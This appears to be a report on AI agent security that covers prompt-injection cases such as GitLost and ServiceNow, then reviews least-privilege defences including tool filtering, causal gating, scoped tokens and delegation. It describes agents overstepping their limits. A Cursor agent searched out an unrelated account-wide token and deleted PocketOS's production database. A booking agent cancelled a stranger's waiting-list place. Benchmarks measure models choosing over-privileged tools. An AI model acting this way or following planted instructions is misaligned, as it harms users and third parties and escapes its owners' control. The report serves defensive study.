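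Separate teams are the available limit that best fits this case. If the record-management agent had been on another team, the planted text could still have misled the first agent, but the Orchestrator would not have found an agent to write the stolen contents into the ticket. AppOmni recommends limiting each team to the agents a specific task needs. It notes that an injection can still succeed, but the attacker can then do only what the agents on that team can do.

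### A GitHub workflow with access to a private repository

GitHub hosts software projects in repositories, which can be public or private. Its Agentic Workflows feature, launched in 2026, lets a developer describe a job in ordinary language for an AI agent to carry out. SiliconANGLE's *‘GitLost’ vulnerability let GitHub’s AI workflows leak private repositories* (2026) explains that the descriptions compile to GitHub Actions, the site's system for running jobs when something happens in a repository.

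On 7 July 2026, the security company Noma disclosed an attack on the feature and named the attack GitLost. The workflow in Noma's demonstration started when someone assigned an issue, according to InfoQ's *Indirect Prompt Injection Exploits GitHub's AI Agent to Leak Private Repository Data* (2026). An issue is a message on a project's page that reports a fault or requests a change, and strangers can usually post one on a public repository. The agent could read issues, post public comments, and read a private repository that belonged to the same organization.

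Expert Insights' *Researchers Trick Misconfigured GitHub AI Agent Into Leaking a Private Repo* (2026) describes how Noma's researchers posted an issue that looked like a routine request. The agent followed the instructions in the issue, read the private repository and published its contents in a comment. SecurityWeek's *Critical Vulnerability Exposes GitHub Agentic Workflows to Prompt Injection* describes the attacker as unauthenticated, which presumably means the attacker needed no access to the victim's organization, since posting an issue requires a GitHub account. The attack also depended on a person or an automated rule to assign the issue and start the workflow.

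GitHub had prepared for attacks of this general kind. Its *Under the hood* (2026), published four months earlier, described how an injection might make an agent collect passwords and keys and hide them in public issues or comments. GitHub's first countermeasure was to isolate the agent in a container, a closed-off environment for running software, behind a firewall that restricts which internet addresses the agent can contact. In GitLost, the data left through a comment on GitHub itself, which is an ordinary product of such a workflow, so a firewall of this kind would not have blocked it.

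Reporters disagreed about what to call the problem. SecurityWeek called it a critical vulnerability in GitHub's product, while Expert Insights described a misconfigured workflow. The Next Web's *‘GitLost’* relayed the researchers' view that no change to the code can fix it, and added that GitHub had not yet documented it. Much of the fault lies in the configuration, because the token that GitHub issues to a workflow covers only that workflow's own repository by default. Someone has to grant wider access before an agent in a public repository can read a private one. But that grant is much more dangerous in a product that routinely reads strangers' text than in an ordinary automated job, and developers may not realize this.

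Agents in automated software pipelines usually have considerable privileges. *GitInject* (2026), a study of prompt injection in such pipelines, lists what agents inherit from the workflows they run in: a repository token, the ability to post comments and run commands, and sometimes the ability to start further workflows. The same agents also read text from anonymous contributors.

Microsoft (2026) found a related gap in Claude Code Action, Anthropic's coding agent for GitHub workflows. The software could remove secrets from the environment in which the agent ran shell commands, but this achieved little because the agent's file-reading tool was not isolated in the same way. That tool could open a system file containing the workflow's key for Anthropic's models. Anthropic blocked access to such files after Microsoft reported the problem. Microsoft began this research after seeing prompt injection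 attempts in public repositories, so people outside research teams have apparently been trying such attacks too.

The most direct safeguard in GitLost would have been a credential that could read only the public repository. The planted issue might still have led the agent to post unwanted content, but anything it copied from the repository would already have been public.

### The deletion of PocketOS's database

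PocketOS makes software that car rental companies use to manage reservations, payments and vehicles. On 24 April 2026, a Cursor agent running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 deleted PocketOS's production database. No attacker was involved. The company's founder described the incident in a post on X, and an employee of Railway, the hosting company, replied on Railway's blog. The two agree on the main events but not on what PocketOS could have done differently.

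In *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*, Crane reports that the agent was doing a routine task in the staging environment, a separate copy of the system for testing. When a credential did not match, the agent tried to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume on Railway. It searched for an API token that would let it do so and found one in a file unrelated to its task. The agent then sent Railway one request, which took nine seconds to delete the volume that held the production database.

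Crane had created the token only to add and remove custom domains, the web addresses at which customers reach a service. Abdelwahab confirms in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* that the token had account scope, the widest that Railway offers, which covers everything in every workspace the account belongs to. Crane says that Railway's process for creating tokens did not warn him of this, and that he would never have stored the token had he known. The Daily WTF, a site that collects stories of software disasters, criticized Railway for issuing such powerful tokens and PocketOS for keeping one among its files.

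Crane also claims that Railway's tokens cannot be restricted and that each is "effectively root", meaning that it permits everything. Abdelwahab replies that Railway had narrower tokens, including ones for a single workspace or project, and that a project token can be confined to one environment. He concedes that the process did not make the right choice obvious. Railway seems to be right that narrower tokens existed, but they limit where a token can be used, while Crane also wanted limits on the types of operation it permits. A token confined to staging would have protected the database. But if the domains belonged to the production service, the token used to manage them would have needed access to production, and Abdelwahab does not say that a project token could have allowed changes to domains while refusing to delete a volume. The only option he describes with granular permissions is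 for third-party apps that act on behalf of a user.

The two accounts also differ on the backups. Crane wrote that the agent's request had deleted them too, because Railway stored them in the same volume, and that the newest copy he could restore was three months old. Customers arrived on Saturday morning to collect cars, and the rental companies had no record of who they were. Crane spent the day helping reconstruct bookings from payment histories, calendars and emails. Abdelwahab explains that the request made the backups look unavailable in Railway's interface, but that Railway also keeps disaster backups at another site, whether or not a customer has configured any. Railway recovered the data, and Tom's Hardware (2026) quotes Crane's message of 27 April confirming the recovery.

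Earlier reports therefore overstate the permanent loss, though the disruption was real. One example is the OECD incident monitor's entry, *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), whose title suggests much more lasting damage than occurred. The entry's summary, labeled as AI-generated, lists a 30-hour outage and significant data loss but does not mention the recovery.

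When Crane asked the agent for an explanation, it produced what he calls a confession. It wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging, and it listed the instructions it had violated. This is weak evidence about the cause, because a model generates an explanation afterwards from the conversation, as it does any other text. One of the quoted rules prohibited destructive commands in git, a program that tracks versions of code, unless the user asked for them. A request to delete a storage volume is not a git command, so even software that strictly enforced this rule would have allowed it. Crane concludes that instructions to a model are "advisory, not enforcing" and that the integrations have to enforce the limits.

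Railway's chief executive first told Crane that the deletion "1000% shouldn't be possible". Abdelwahab later said that the API had always authenticated the caller and then run the command. Railway's dashboard already delayed deletions by 48 hours so that users could undo them, and Railway has since added the same delay to the API.

Abdelwahab recommends Railway's MCP extension for agents. It uses short-lived tokens and a fixed list of tools, which he thinks makes it impossible for an agent to go rogue. That claim is too strong, because the PocketOS agent could read files and send its own requests, so a token on disk would have given it direct access to the API no matter how carefully Railway had built the extension.

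The deletion would have failed if the token had only been able to change domains. The 48-hour delay would have let the request go through but made the deletion reversible, and PocketOS might have lost minutes instead of a weekend.

### The agent that removed a stranger from a gym's waiting list

The PocketOS agent used a credential that nobody meant it to have. In a case ABC News reported on 10 August 2026, an agent apparently needed no special credential, because a gym's booking system did not check who owned a booking before cancelling it.

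An Australian man whom the press calls Andrew was using OpenClaw, a program that lets a model carry out tasks online, to book morning classes at his gym. Information Age, the magazine of the Australian Computer Society, reports that the agent found a way around the booking limits and reserved classes months in advance. Andrew was fourth on the waiting list for another class and asked whether the agent could move him up. As a test, the agent cancelled the waiting-list spot of the person in first place, which moved Andrew up to third. When he asked the agent to undo this, it replied that it could not add the person back.

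Outlets describe Andrew's second request differently. Axios' *Tenacious AI agents expose dark side of machine autonomy* (2026) reports that he asked the agent to move him up, whereas Information Age and NDTV's *AI Assistant Hacks Gym Booking System* report that he asked whether it was possible. If he only asked a question, the agent changed a live system to answer it, a mistake like the shop chatbot's. If he asked to be moved up, the agent did roughly what he wanted in a way he had not approved. A notice from the Australian Signals Directorate (ASD, 2026) takes the second view, treating the case as an example of "specification gaming", in which an agent achieves the stated goal through a loophole that conflicts with the user's intention.

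This case has the weakest evidence of the five. The story comes from Andrew, who works for a company that sells AI products to businesses, and Information Age notes that many people doubt it for that reason. ABC News published parts of his conversation with the agent. The directorate's notice relies on the ABC report, so it doesn't independently confirm the story. The booking software's maker told ABC that it does not discuss specific security matters. Anthropic, whose Claude models Andrew reportedly used, declined to comment, according to Entrepreneur's *A Man Asked His AI Assistant to Book a Gym Class*. Peter Steinberger, who created OpenClaw, told Information Age that any similar program could have done the same. He also pointed out that nobody had specified the exact model, and said that the latest models from leading laboratories usually reject such behaviour.

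If the account is accurate, the booking system lacked the same ownership check that the shop needed for order 4472. Niusha Shafiabady, a professor at Australian Catholic University, told Information Age that the AI had not created the flaw, only found it faster than a person would. A customer with some technical skill could presumably have cancelled the same booking.

Andrew could not have added this check, since the server belonged to someone else. The most useful limit he could have set was a rule that the agent needed his approval before changing anything. The directorate recommends such human review, particularly where an agent deals with third-party services or other users. Review would have helped only if the approval request had made clear that the change would cancel a stranger's place. The ownership check would have worked whether or not Andrew was paying attention, and it would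 have protected the other customers from every agent and person using the system.

### The cases compared

The last column of the table gives one limit that fits each case. In most of them another would have worked as well.

| Case | Type | Privilege within reach | What set it off | Result | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supabase, 2025 | Demonstration | Database account exempt from row-level rules | Instructions in a customer's support ticket | Private data written into the attacker's ticket | Account that reads only the ticket table |
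| ServiceNow, 2025 | Demonstration | Administrator's rights, plus a second agent that could edit records | Instructions in an ordinary user's ticket | Restricted ticket copied to that user | Separate teams for the two agents |
| GitHub, July 2026 | Demonstration | Read access to a private repository | Instructions in a public issue | Private contents posted in a public comment | Credential for the public repository only |
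| PocketOS, April 2026 | Accident | Token for a whole hosting account | Credential mismatch during a routine task | Production database deleted, later recovered | Token that can only change domains |
| Gym booking, August 2026 | Accident, on the user's account | Cancellation of any customer's place | User's request about a waiting list | Stranger removed from the list | Ownership check on the gym's server |

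One demonstration is enough to prove that an attack is possible with a given set of privileges, but five cases cannot show how often such failures happen. Suppose $N$ is the number of agent runs across all companies, $p$ the chance that a run ends in a serious failure and $r$ the share of failures that someone makes public. The number of published cases is then roughly

$$C \approx N \cdot p \cdot r.$$

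Only $C$ is known. Two published accidents would imply a failure rate of one in 50,000 if they came from a million runs and one failure in ten was made public, but one in 500 million if they came from a billion runs and every failure was made public. Collecting more cases would not solve this, because the number of runs and the share of failures made public would still be unknown, as they are for OWASP's incident data.

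Publication also favours certain kinds of cases. Security companies choose widely used products and settings under which an attack will succeed, and some sell the remedy. The three demonstrations therefore give no success rate, even for the products the researchers tested. Accidents become public when the victim is willing to talk and the story is striking. A deleted production database is striking enough, but a few wrongly edited customer records probably aren't, and a company that discovers them has good reasons to keep quiet. The share of attacks in the table doesn't show what share of all incidents are attacks, because it depends on which cases people published and which of those this comparison includes.

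The limits in the last column are inferences from the published accounts, and nobody appears to have repeated these cases with the limits in place. The cases also provide little evidence of how often such limits already work. If PocketOS's token had covered only domains, for example, Railway's API would have returned an error, and Crane would have had no reason to write about it.

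## Giving the model fewer and narrower tools

A developer can remove a model's access to some tools before deciding how to check calls to the rest, and there are often many to remove. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa, 2026) describes a coding assistant connected to GitHub with a broad access token. It can use about 40 tools, including 16 that can write, in every repository its user can access. To summarize one repository's open issues, it needs only two read-only tools and access to that repository.

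### Removing, splitting and narrowing

The first step is to disconnect every extension that no current task uses. Suppose the shop's chatbot still has a coupon extension from last year's sale. Even if the model never calls it, the host program gives the model its description, and anyone who can edit that description can plant instructions there. Call logs help find unused extensions. But a tool for gift returns may go unused until January, so the developer should also check which tools the chatbot's intended tasks need.

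Next, the developer splits any extension that mixes ordinary and administrative functions. In the shop, this is the extension that offers both `send_reply` and `start_maintenance`:

| | Reply extension | Maintenance extension |
|---|---|---|
| Tool | `send_reply` | `start_maintenance` |
| Connected to | Support chatbot | Operations assistant |
| Its account can | Post chat messages | Stop and restart the chat service |

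The two extensions should run as separate programs under separate accounts, because a fault in the reply extension could still take the chat down if they shared an account. Separating them doesn't protect the operations assistant from being misled. If that assistant reads customer reviews, or takes work from the chatbot as ServiceNow's agents did from one another, planted text could still lead it to call the maintenance function.

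The third step is to replace open-ended tools, such as one that runs any shell command or fetches any web address, with narrower ones. A shell can do whatever its account permits, so leaving one connected may restore functions the developer has just removed. A tool that fetches any address can leak stolen text just as a chat window that displays images can. If the chatbot only needs to track parcels, the shop can give it `get_tracking`, which accepts a parcel number and builds the courier's web address in ordinary code. The shop then has to write more code when it changes courier. This replacement may not be practical for a coding agent, because its developer cannot list the necessary commands in advance.

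Finally, the developer fixes the arguments that the model has no need to choose. With `send_reply` the model supplies only the text, and the host program supplies the chat. The shop can treat orders the same way by replacing `get_order` with a tool that takes no arguments:

```json
{ "name": "list_my_orders", "arguments": {} }
```

The host program adds the customer's number from the login session, and the extension returns that customer's recent orders. The extension no longer accepts an order number, so the model cannot pass it 4472. This works only if the customer number comes from the session. If the extension accepted it from the model's output, the model could again request another customer's orders, this time by supplying that customer's number.

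*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) applies least privilege to the data a tool returns, as well as to the tool list and the arguments. A customer tracking a parcel needs its status and delivery date, so the tool can leave out the billing address.

### Hiding a tool does not disable it

If the host program leaves a tool off the list it sends to the model, the model is less likely to call it, but models sometimes produce tool names that aren't on the list. *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?* (Parkinson, Vallati and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on 544 simulated tasks. After its first error, the small model Llama-3.1-8B called a tool that did not exist in 96 tasks under ordinary conditions and in 296 when the tool descriptions included privilege labels.

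Those calls did nothing because no function had the names the model produced. But the shop's original extension does have a `start_maintenance` function. A model that has never seen the name could guess it or copy it from an attacker's message, and the extension would run the function.

The host program therefore has to compare each call with the list it sent and refuse any call that isn't on it. This check doesn't help if an attacker reaches the extension by another route, for example with a stolen token. Removing the function from the extension also covers that case, and a limited database role or token scope adds further protection.

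### Filtering tools at each step with AgenTRIM

A fixed tool list, like an account with fixed permissions, grants more access than the agent needs. *AgenTRIM* (Betser, Bose and colleagues, 2026) reduces the list while the agent works.

Before deployment, AgenTRIM builds an inventory of an agent's tools. It searches the agent's code for possible tools, prompts the agent to use each one in a controlled environment, and keeps those that the execution record shows were run. It then rewrites their descriptions to match what they did. By default, it labels tools that make lasting changes outside the agent as high-risk, and read-only tools as low-risk. Across 500 test agents, each with a random selection from a pool of 20 tools, the inventory found 99.7% of the tools and included no false entries. Rewriting the descriptions also stopped attacks that used instructions hidden in the original descriptions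 to make agents call extra tools.

At run time, AgenTRIM repeats these steps:

1. The model proposes one or more tool calls.
2. A filter sets the tools available for this step. If every proposed call is high-risk, only the proposed tools are available. Otherwise, all low-risk tools are available and any high-risk call has to wait.
3. A judge, which relies on a language model, approves or rejects each remaining high-risk call. It sees a short summary of the task's progress but not the agent's reasoning.
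4. After the approved calls run, a status manager updates the summary from the user's request, the calls and their results.

With $S_k$ for the tools proposed at step $k$, and $T_L$ and $T_H$ for the low-risk and high-risk tools, the filter's rule reduces to

$$T_k = \begin{cases} S_k & \text{if } S_k \subseteq T_H, \\ T_L & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

Under this rule, if an injected instruction leads the model to propose only `send_money`, the filter makes `send_money` available. Only the judge can then stop the payment, and it relies on a summary that draws on tool results, which may contain the attacker's text. Least privilege at each step therefore depends partly on a model's judgement. In the component tests, attacks succeeded more often when Betser and colleagues removed the judge, which fits this reading.

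Betser and colleagues tested the whole AgenTRIM system on AgentDojo, a benchmark that simulates office, messaging, banking and travel work, with 97 ordinary tasks and 629 versions containing injected instructions. AgenTRIM had a lower attack success rate than any of the benchmark's own defences, and it completed more tasks than the unprotected agent, with and without attacks. It also preserved more of the agent's usefulness than four other published defences, but the results for those four came from their original papers, so the conditions may have differed. Runs took about 1.85 times as long and cost about twice as much.

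The default labels would be a poor fit for the shop. Looking up a stranger's order only reads data, so it counts as low-risk and never reaches the judge. Fetching a web address is treated the same way, even if the address contains stolen text. Companies can set their own labels, and the shop would need to do so.

### Causal gating

Iyer and Suresh Babu (2026), in *Capability Minimization as a Safety Primitive*, propose a stricter filter called risk-aware causal gating. It does not wait for the model to propose a call. Each tool has a written contract that states which facts must hold before it runs, which facts it produces, its cost, its risk level and any facts that authorize its use. At each step, the gate does the following:

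1. It searches for the sequence of tools $\pi$ that leads from the current facts to the goal with the lowest score, $\sum_{i \in \pi} c_i + \lambda \sum_{i \in \pi} r_i$. Here $c_i$ is a tool's cost and $r_i$ its risk penalty, which is 0 for low, 1 for medium and 4 for high risk. The operator chooses $\lambda$, the weight given to risk.
2. It takes the tools on that path that could run next.
3. It removes any medium- or high-risk tool whose authorizing facts are missing.
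4. If no tool remains, it offers the lowest-risk trusted tool that can establish a missing fact, such as a confirmation step. If there is no such tool, it stops and asks for outside help.

Suppose a user asks an agent to reply to Dana's email about a budget. The path is to search for the email, read it, draft a reply and send it. The send tool stays unavailable until the fact `recipient_confirmed` is present. If the user only wants a summary, the send tool never appears because sending is not on the path. Like the shop's host program, the software that runs the calls has to refuse any tool that isn't on the current list, which Iyer and Suresh Babu state as an assumption of their method.

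Iyer and Suresh Babu's benchmark, RiskGate, has 100 tools and 182 tasks. In 80 of the tasks, a risky tool looks useful before anything has authorized it. Each of these 80 tasks has three differently worded injections, for a total of 240 attacks. For the main test, they replaced the language model with a program that follows every injection if the target tool is visible, so the results do not depend on a model's ability to resist.

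| Tools made visible | Risky tools visible per step | Attacks that succeeded | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 100 | 26.00 | 100% | 100% |
| Ten best keyword matches | 2.66 | 100% | 100% |
| All that could run now | 1.51 | 75% | 100% |
| Next on the shortest path | 0.20 | 25% | 100% |
| Causal gating, $\lambda = 2$ | 0.18 | 0% | 100% |
| Causal gating, $\lambda = 0.5$ | 0.15 | 0% | 89% |

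Keyword matching hid most of the risky tools without stopping a single attack, so a short tool list is not necessarily safe. Iyer and Suresh Babu then tested seven hosted language models, and on every one 25% of attacks succeeded with the shortest path and none with gating. We can learn little about the models from these identical results, because the 25% corresponds to the 20 of 80 tasks that the researchers built with a dangerous shortcut, and they forced the models to choose a tool where possible.

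Gating fails if an attacker can forge the authorizing facts. When injected text could set them, the success rate returned to 25%. Even without forgery, the send tool can become available just after the model has read text that may be hostile, because in the benchmark reading Dana's email sets `recipient_confirmed`. The gate doesn't check what the model then writes or to whom. Someone also has to write the contracts and turn each request into a formal goal, which the benchmark supplies. Iyer and Suresh Babu have not yet tested the method on a benchmark that others wrote.

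### When models choose more privilege than they need

Even a short list of tools may offer several ways to do the same job. *When Lower Privileges Suffice* (Yang, Bu and colleagues, 2026) measures how often models choose a more privileged tool than the task requires. Its benchmark, ToolPrivBench, contains the 544 simulated tasks that Parkinson, Vallati and colleagues later reused. Each task comes with three standard tools and three with more privilege, and any of the six can complete it. For example, a model can change an employee's manager through the ordinary personnel system or by writing directly to the employee database, which skips validation.

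The first call to each standard tool fails with a temporary error, such as the service being down for maintenance, but a second call succeeds. The stronger tools always work. Yang and colleagues count a run as over-privileged if, within five turns, the model calls a stronger tool before trying all three standard ones.

Six of the eleven models did this in more than 30% of tasks. The rate was 64.9% for the small open model Qwen3-8B and 55.9% for Llama-3.1-8B, but below 10% for Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.2 and GLM-5. Most models were especially likely to use administrator rights or bypass a safety check.

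Temporary failures seem to account for much of this. GPT-5.2 started with a stronger tool in only five tasks. In 13 tasks it switched to a stronger tool after trying one standard tool, and in 35 it switched after trying two. Parkinson and colleagues made a more direct comparison by also running three small models with no failures. Without failures, Qwen3-8B used a stronger tool in 8.1% of tasks, compared with an over-privileged rate of 56.6% with failures. Llama-3.1-8B's rate was 12.9% with or without failures, far below the 55.9% that Yang and colleagues found, so the rates depend on the test setup as well as the model.

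A host program could retry temporary errors itself before passing them to the model. Neither team tested this, but it would remove the event that most often came before a stronger call.

Yang and colleagues found that instructing the model to prefer minimal permissions and retry at the same privilege level lowered its over-privileged rate, but helped less once standard tools had failed. General safety training did not reliably lower that rate. It reduced Qwen2.5-7B's score on a test of harmful behaviour from 41.9% to 6.7%, but the model's over-privileged rate rose from 50.4% to 60.7%.

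Training the models to avoid unnecessary privilege worked better. They were trained on 1,994 example runs, then with rewards in simulation. The reward was 1 for finishing with standard tools only, 0.3 for turning to a stronger tool after trying all the standard ones, and −1 for using one before that. The over-privileged rate fell to 27.0% for Qwen3-8B, 39.7% for Qwen3-4B and 18.9% for a version of Qwen3-4B that reasons before acting. Scores on general tests stayed at or above 95.8% of their original values.

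These results may overstate how well the training works. In both training and testing, each standard tool failed once and then worked, so the models may have learned that pattern. The measure also doesn't count calls to a stronger tool after all three standard tools have failed once, even though a retry would have succeeded. The reward gives partial credit for these calls. *Task-Conditioned Least-Privilege Learning for Executable Terminal and MCP Agents* (2026) proposes related training that penalizes only authority beyond what a task needs.

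### Do narrow tools make agents useless?

A defence that blocks everything would get a perfect score for stopping attacks, so *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* recommends also measuring wrongful refusals, delay and the burden on users.

Causal gating's results depended heavily on one setting, $\lambda$. With $\lambda = 2$ it completed every task, but with $\lambda = 0.5$ it failed half of those that required a risky action, because it never made the necessary tool available. AgenTRIM's results are better evidence that filtering need not reduce usefulness, since they come from a benchmark that its developers did not write. But both benchmarks fix the tools and tasks in advance, whereas the next request to a general assistant may need something nobody planned for.

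Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa propose elastic least privilege for such assistants. An agent starts with a small baseline of privileges and can borrow more, up to a limit set by its owner. Software outside the model grants each extra privilege for a limited time and deducts from a budget that refills. The model is given the amount each option would deduct, and can return a privilege early to save budget. A separate ceiling forbids certain combinations regardless of the remaining budget, such as untrusted input and sensitive data together with a way to send data out or change things.

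The charge per minute is

$$\rho = \frac{1}{1-\phi} \sum_g h_g w_g.$$

The sum covers the borrowed privileges. The weight $w_g$ is 1 for reading, 3 for writing and 9 for administering, and $h_g$ starts at 1 and rises with repeated requests. The fraction $\phi$ is the share of a forbidden combination that the session already contains. It does not fall when the agent returns a privilege, because the model may still have the data it read.

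In the proposal's worked example, an agent must fix a failed build after reading public issues, which gives it one of the three forbidden properties. Reading the code uses $1.5 \times 1 = 1.5$ units of its budget a minute. Write access to a public repository adds a second property, which doubles the multiplier to 3, so reading and writing together use $3 \times (1 + 3) = 12$ units a minute. The agent uses 93 units if it reads first, borrows write access only for the repair and then returns both permissions, compared with 240 if it borrows both for 20 minutes from the start. In a second run, an injected instruction makes the agent collect private code. The budget runs out after the agent has gained access to eight private repositories, and the ceiling blocks publication. Both runs are simulations with illustrative settings, and a budget is weak protection against a leak that takes seconds.

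The steering also depends on whether models respond to cost labels. In their eight-model experiment, Parkinson and colleagues tested this on ToolPrivBench by adding an unenforced label, such as "administer, cost 9/10", to each tool's description. The first four columns below show the over-privileged rate, and the last two show the share of tasks completed without any stronger tool.

| Model | No change | Labels | Instruction | Both | Safely completed, no change | Safely completed, both |
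|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 56.6% | 40.6% | 29.8% | 16.2% | 6.4% | 12.7% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 63.4% | 48.0% | 21.3% | 6.8% | 11.8% | 31.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 12.9% | 3.9% | 7.9% | 2.0% | 69.1% | 51.8% |
| DeepSeek-v3.2 | 18.6% | 5.7% | 5.0% | 0.9% | 3.9% | 30.7% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 18.0% | 5.5% | 3.9% | 1.7% | 5.5% | 30.7% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 38.4% | 19.1% | 9.9% | 2.9% | 18.8% | 51.1% |
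| GPT-5.2 | 5.7% | 2.4% | 1.5% | 0.0% | 50.9% | 65.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1.5% | 1.1% | 0.7% | 0.9% | 11.9% | 20.0% |

Labels alone mostly delayed the call to a stronger tool. In a task that required publishing an article, Qwen3.5-397B with labels alone tried each of the three standard tools once and then used a stronger one. The over-privileged rate does not count that call. With labels and the instruction, the model retried the first standard tool, which worked. The content of the labels mattered, since notes about response times in the same format did not significantly lower the over-privileged rate for any model.

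Most models completed only slightly fewer tasks. With both changes, Qwen3.5-397B completed 90.4% of tasks by any means, down from 96.0%. Llama-3.1-8B was the exception, falling from 82.0% to 53.9%, largely because it called tools that did not exist. Claude Sonnet 4.6 completed only 19.9% even without changes, because it usually tried each standard tool once, then stopped and reported the failure. The instruction alone raised this to 32.0%.

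The stronger tools stayed available in all these runs. If they had been removed, every task would still have been achievable, because each standard tool worked on the second call, but a model that gave up after one error would have failed.

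## Whose identity and credentials a tool call uses

The tools that remain still need credentials. Suppose the online shop's document store holds 50,000 documents, and Priya, who buys stock, can open 1,200 of them. She asks the staff's office assistant to read a supplier contract, document C-204. The supplier has hidden an instruction in the contract that leads the model to look for other documents. How many it can read depends on whose credential the extension presents.

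### One document, three identities

With a shared service account, the extension logs in as `doc-service` for every employee. The account needs access to any document an employee may ask for, so it can open all 50,000. The manipulated model can therefore read the board's minutes as well as C-204. The store's audit log records that `doc-service` read C-204 at 14:02 but doesn't include Priya's name. The host program may keep its own record of who was using the assistant, but if ten employees were using it at 14:02, an investigator has to guess which of them made the request. In Help Net Security's *Immuta CISO predicts critical AI incidents at major enterprises within 18 months*, Michael Scott, the chief information security officer of the data security company Immuta, says a security team can't tell from a log entry about a service account who authorized the access or why.

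The extension can instead use Priya's own authority, through her password or a token the store issued for her. The model can then read at most her 1,200 documents, which include her team's salary reviews even though these have nothing to do with supplier contracts. If the credential also permits editing and sharing, the model can do those things too. The log entry reads "Priya read C-204", as if she had opened it herself, and if the model then opens 40 salary reviews, the log will attribute those reads to her too. Fisher (2026) discussed this practice in *Back to the Future*, on NIST's blog. According to a Japanese report on the post, @IT's *ヒューマン・イン・ザ・ループ万能説崩壊 NISTが提唱するAIエージェント運用のあるべき姿* (2026), shared credentials also create legal and privacy problems where it matters who acted, as in financial transactions.

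The assistant can also have an identity of its own and act for Priya. The shop sets a ceiling on what this assistant may ever read, say 8,000 contracts and product sheets. The store allows a call only if both Priya and the assistant may make it, which leaves 400 documents. Let $P(u)$ be what user $u$ may do, $C(g)$ the ceiling for agent $g$, and $S(t)$ what the credential for task $t$ permits. The agent can then do only what is in

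$$P(u) \cap C(g) \cap S(t).$$

If the credential for Priya's request covers only the six contracts with this supplier, the model can read six documents.

| Credential | Documents the manipulated model can read | Entry in the store's log |
|---|---|---|
| Shared service account | 50,000 | `doc-service` read C-204 |
| Priya's own | 1,200 | Priya read C-204 |
| The assistant's, acting for Priya | 400 | `office-assistant` read C-204 for Priya |
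| The same, limited to one supplier | 6 | `office-assistant` read C-204 for Priya |

The store has to check the permissions of both the user and the assistant. If it checked only the assistant's, anyone using the assistant could reach 8,000 documents, including 7,600 that Priya cannot open. The assistant would then be a confused deputy, although its requests would be better documented than those made as `doc-service`.

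### What roles, scopes and tokens can limit

A database role is a named set of privileges that the database gives to accounts. A read-only role for contracts takes one line of SQL:

```sql
GRANT SELECT ON contracts TO contract_reader;
```

An extension that logs in with only this role can read the contracts table, but the database rejects any command to change or delete a row. The role can still read every row unless the database also has row-level rules that apply to the account. In the Supabase demonstration, those rules did not apply to the account used. The role also doesn't identify the user, so on its own it is like the shared service account with narrower permissions.

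OAuth is a standard that lets a program act on a person's account without knowing the password. *MiniScope* (Zhu, Tseng and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual sequence. The program sends the user to the service's own login page, where the user signs in and agrees to the access. The service then issues a temporary access token, which the program attaches to its calls. Each token carries one or more scopes. In an example from *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), a reporting agent holds only the scopes `data:read` and `analysis:run`, and only a human administrator holds `admin:config`. The server refuses any call whose token lacks the required scope.

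Scopes are coarse, however. *Beyond OAuth* (2026) notes that a scope permits a type of operation, such as starting a transfer, rather than the particular operation that the user's task implies. With a `documents.read` scope, the assistant could open Priya's salary reviews as well as C-204. *Runtime Authorization for Resources Acquired by AI Agents* (2026) lists two additions to OAuth that help. Resource indicators restrict a token to a particular service, so the mail service would reject a token meant for the document store. Rich Authorization Requests carry structured details, which could name C-204 and the action "read", but this works only if the service supports such details.

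Lifetime matters because an ordinary access token works for whoever holds it. If a thief copies a token, the time available to use it is

$$w = \min(\ell, d),$$

where $\ell$ is the token's remaining life and $d$ is the time until someone revokes it. A token with ten minutes left gives the thief at most ten minutes, even if nobody notices the theft. But many programs also hold a refresh token, which they use to obtain new access tokens when the old ones expire. If the thief can use that as well, $\ell$ becomes the life of the refresh token, which may be months. One of the measures in Fisher's post, according to @IT, is DPoP, which makes a stolen token harder for anyone else to use. It ties the token to a private key, and the program has to prove with each request that it holds that key.

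Short token lifetimes don't help if an attacker has the signing key, because the attacker can then forge tokens with any expiry time. NIST's guidelines on protecting tokens, IR 8587 (NIST, 2026), finalized in September, so also cover protecting the key and limiting its use. *NIST and CISA finalize playbook to stop token theft and forgery* (Help Net Security, 2026) reports that the guidelines cite an attack in which foreign hackers used a stolen signing key to forge tokens for government email accounts. The hackers took more than 60,000 emails from one agency.

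Token exchange, another OAuth addition, can put two names in one token. The assistant sends Priya's token and its own to the authorization server, the component that issues tokens, and asks for a new token for the document store. The content of the new token might look like this:

```json
{ "sub": "priya",
  "act": { "sub": "office-assistant" },
  "aud": "document-store",
  "scope": "contracts.read",
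  "exp": 1793026800 }
```

Here `sub` is the user, `act` is the agent acting for her, and `aud` is the service that should accept the token. The number is the expiry time, in seconds since the start of 1970. This form of exchange is called delegation. The standard also allows impersonation, in which the new token names only Priya, and the store again cannot distinguish her from the assistant. A company that adopts token exchange therefore still has to choose delegation and make sure the store logs both the user and the agent.

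### The theft of Salesloft Drift's tokens

Drift is an AI chatbot for company websites, sold by Salesloft. Many customers connected it to Salesforce, where they keep their sales and support records, and Drift held OAuth tokens for these connections. In August 2025 an attacker used stolen tokens to copy large amounts of data from Salesforce.

Salesloft traced the theft to its GitHub account. According to the company's statement, quoted in Infosecurity Magazine's *Salesloft*, the attacker had access to the account between March and June 2025, downloaded content from several repositories and added a guest user. The attacker then entered Drift's environment on Amazon's cloud service and took the customers' tokens. CyberScoop noted that Salesloft did not explain how the attacker got into the GitHub account.

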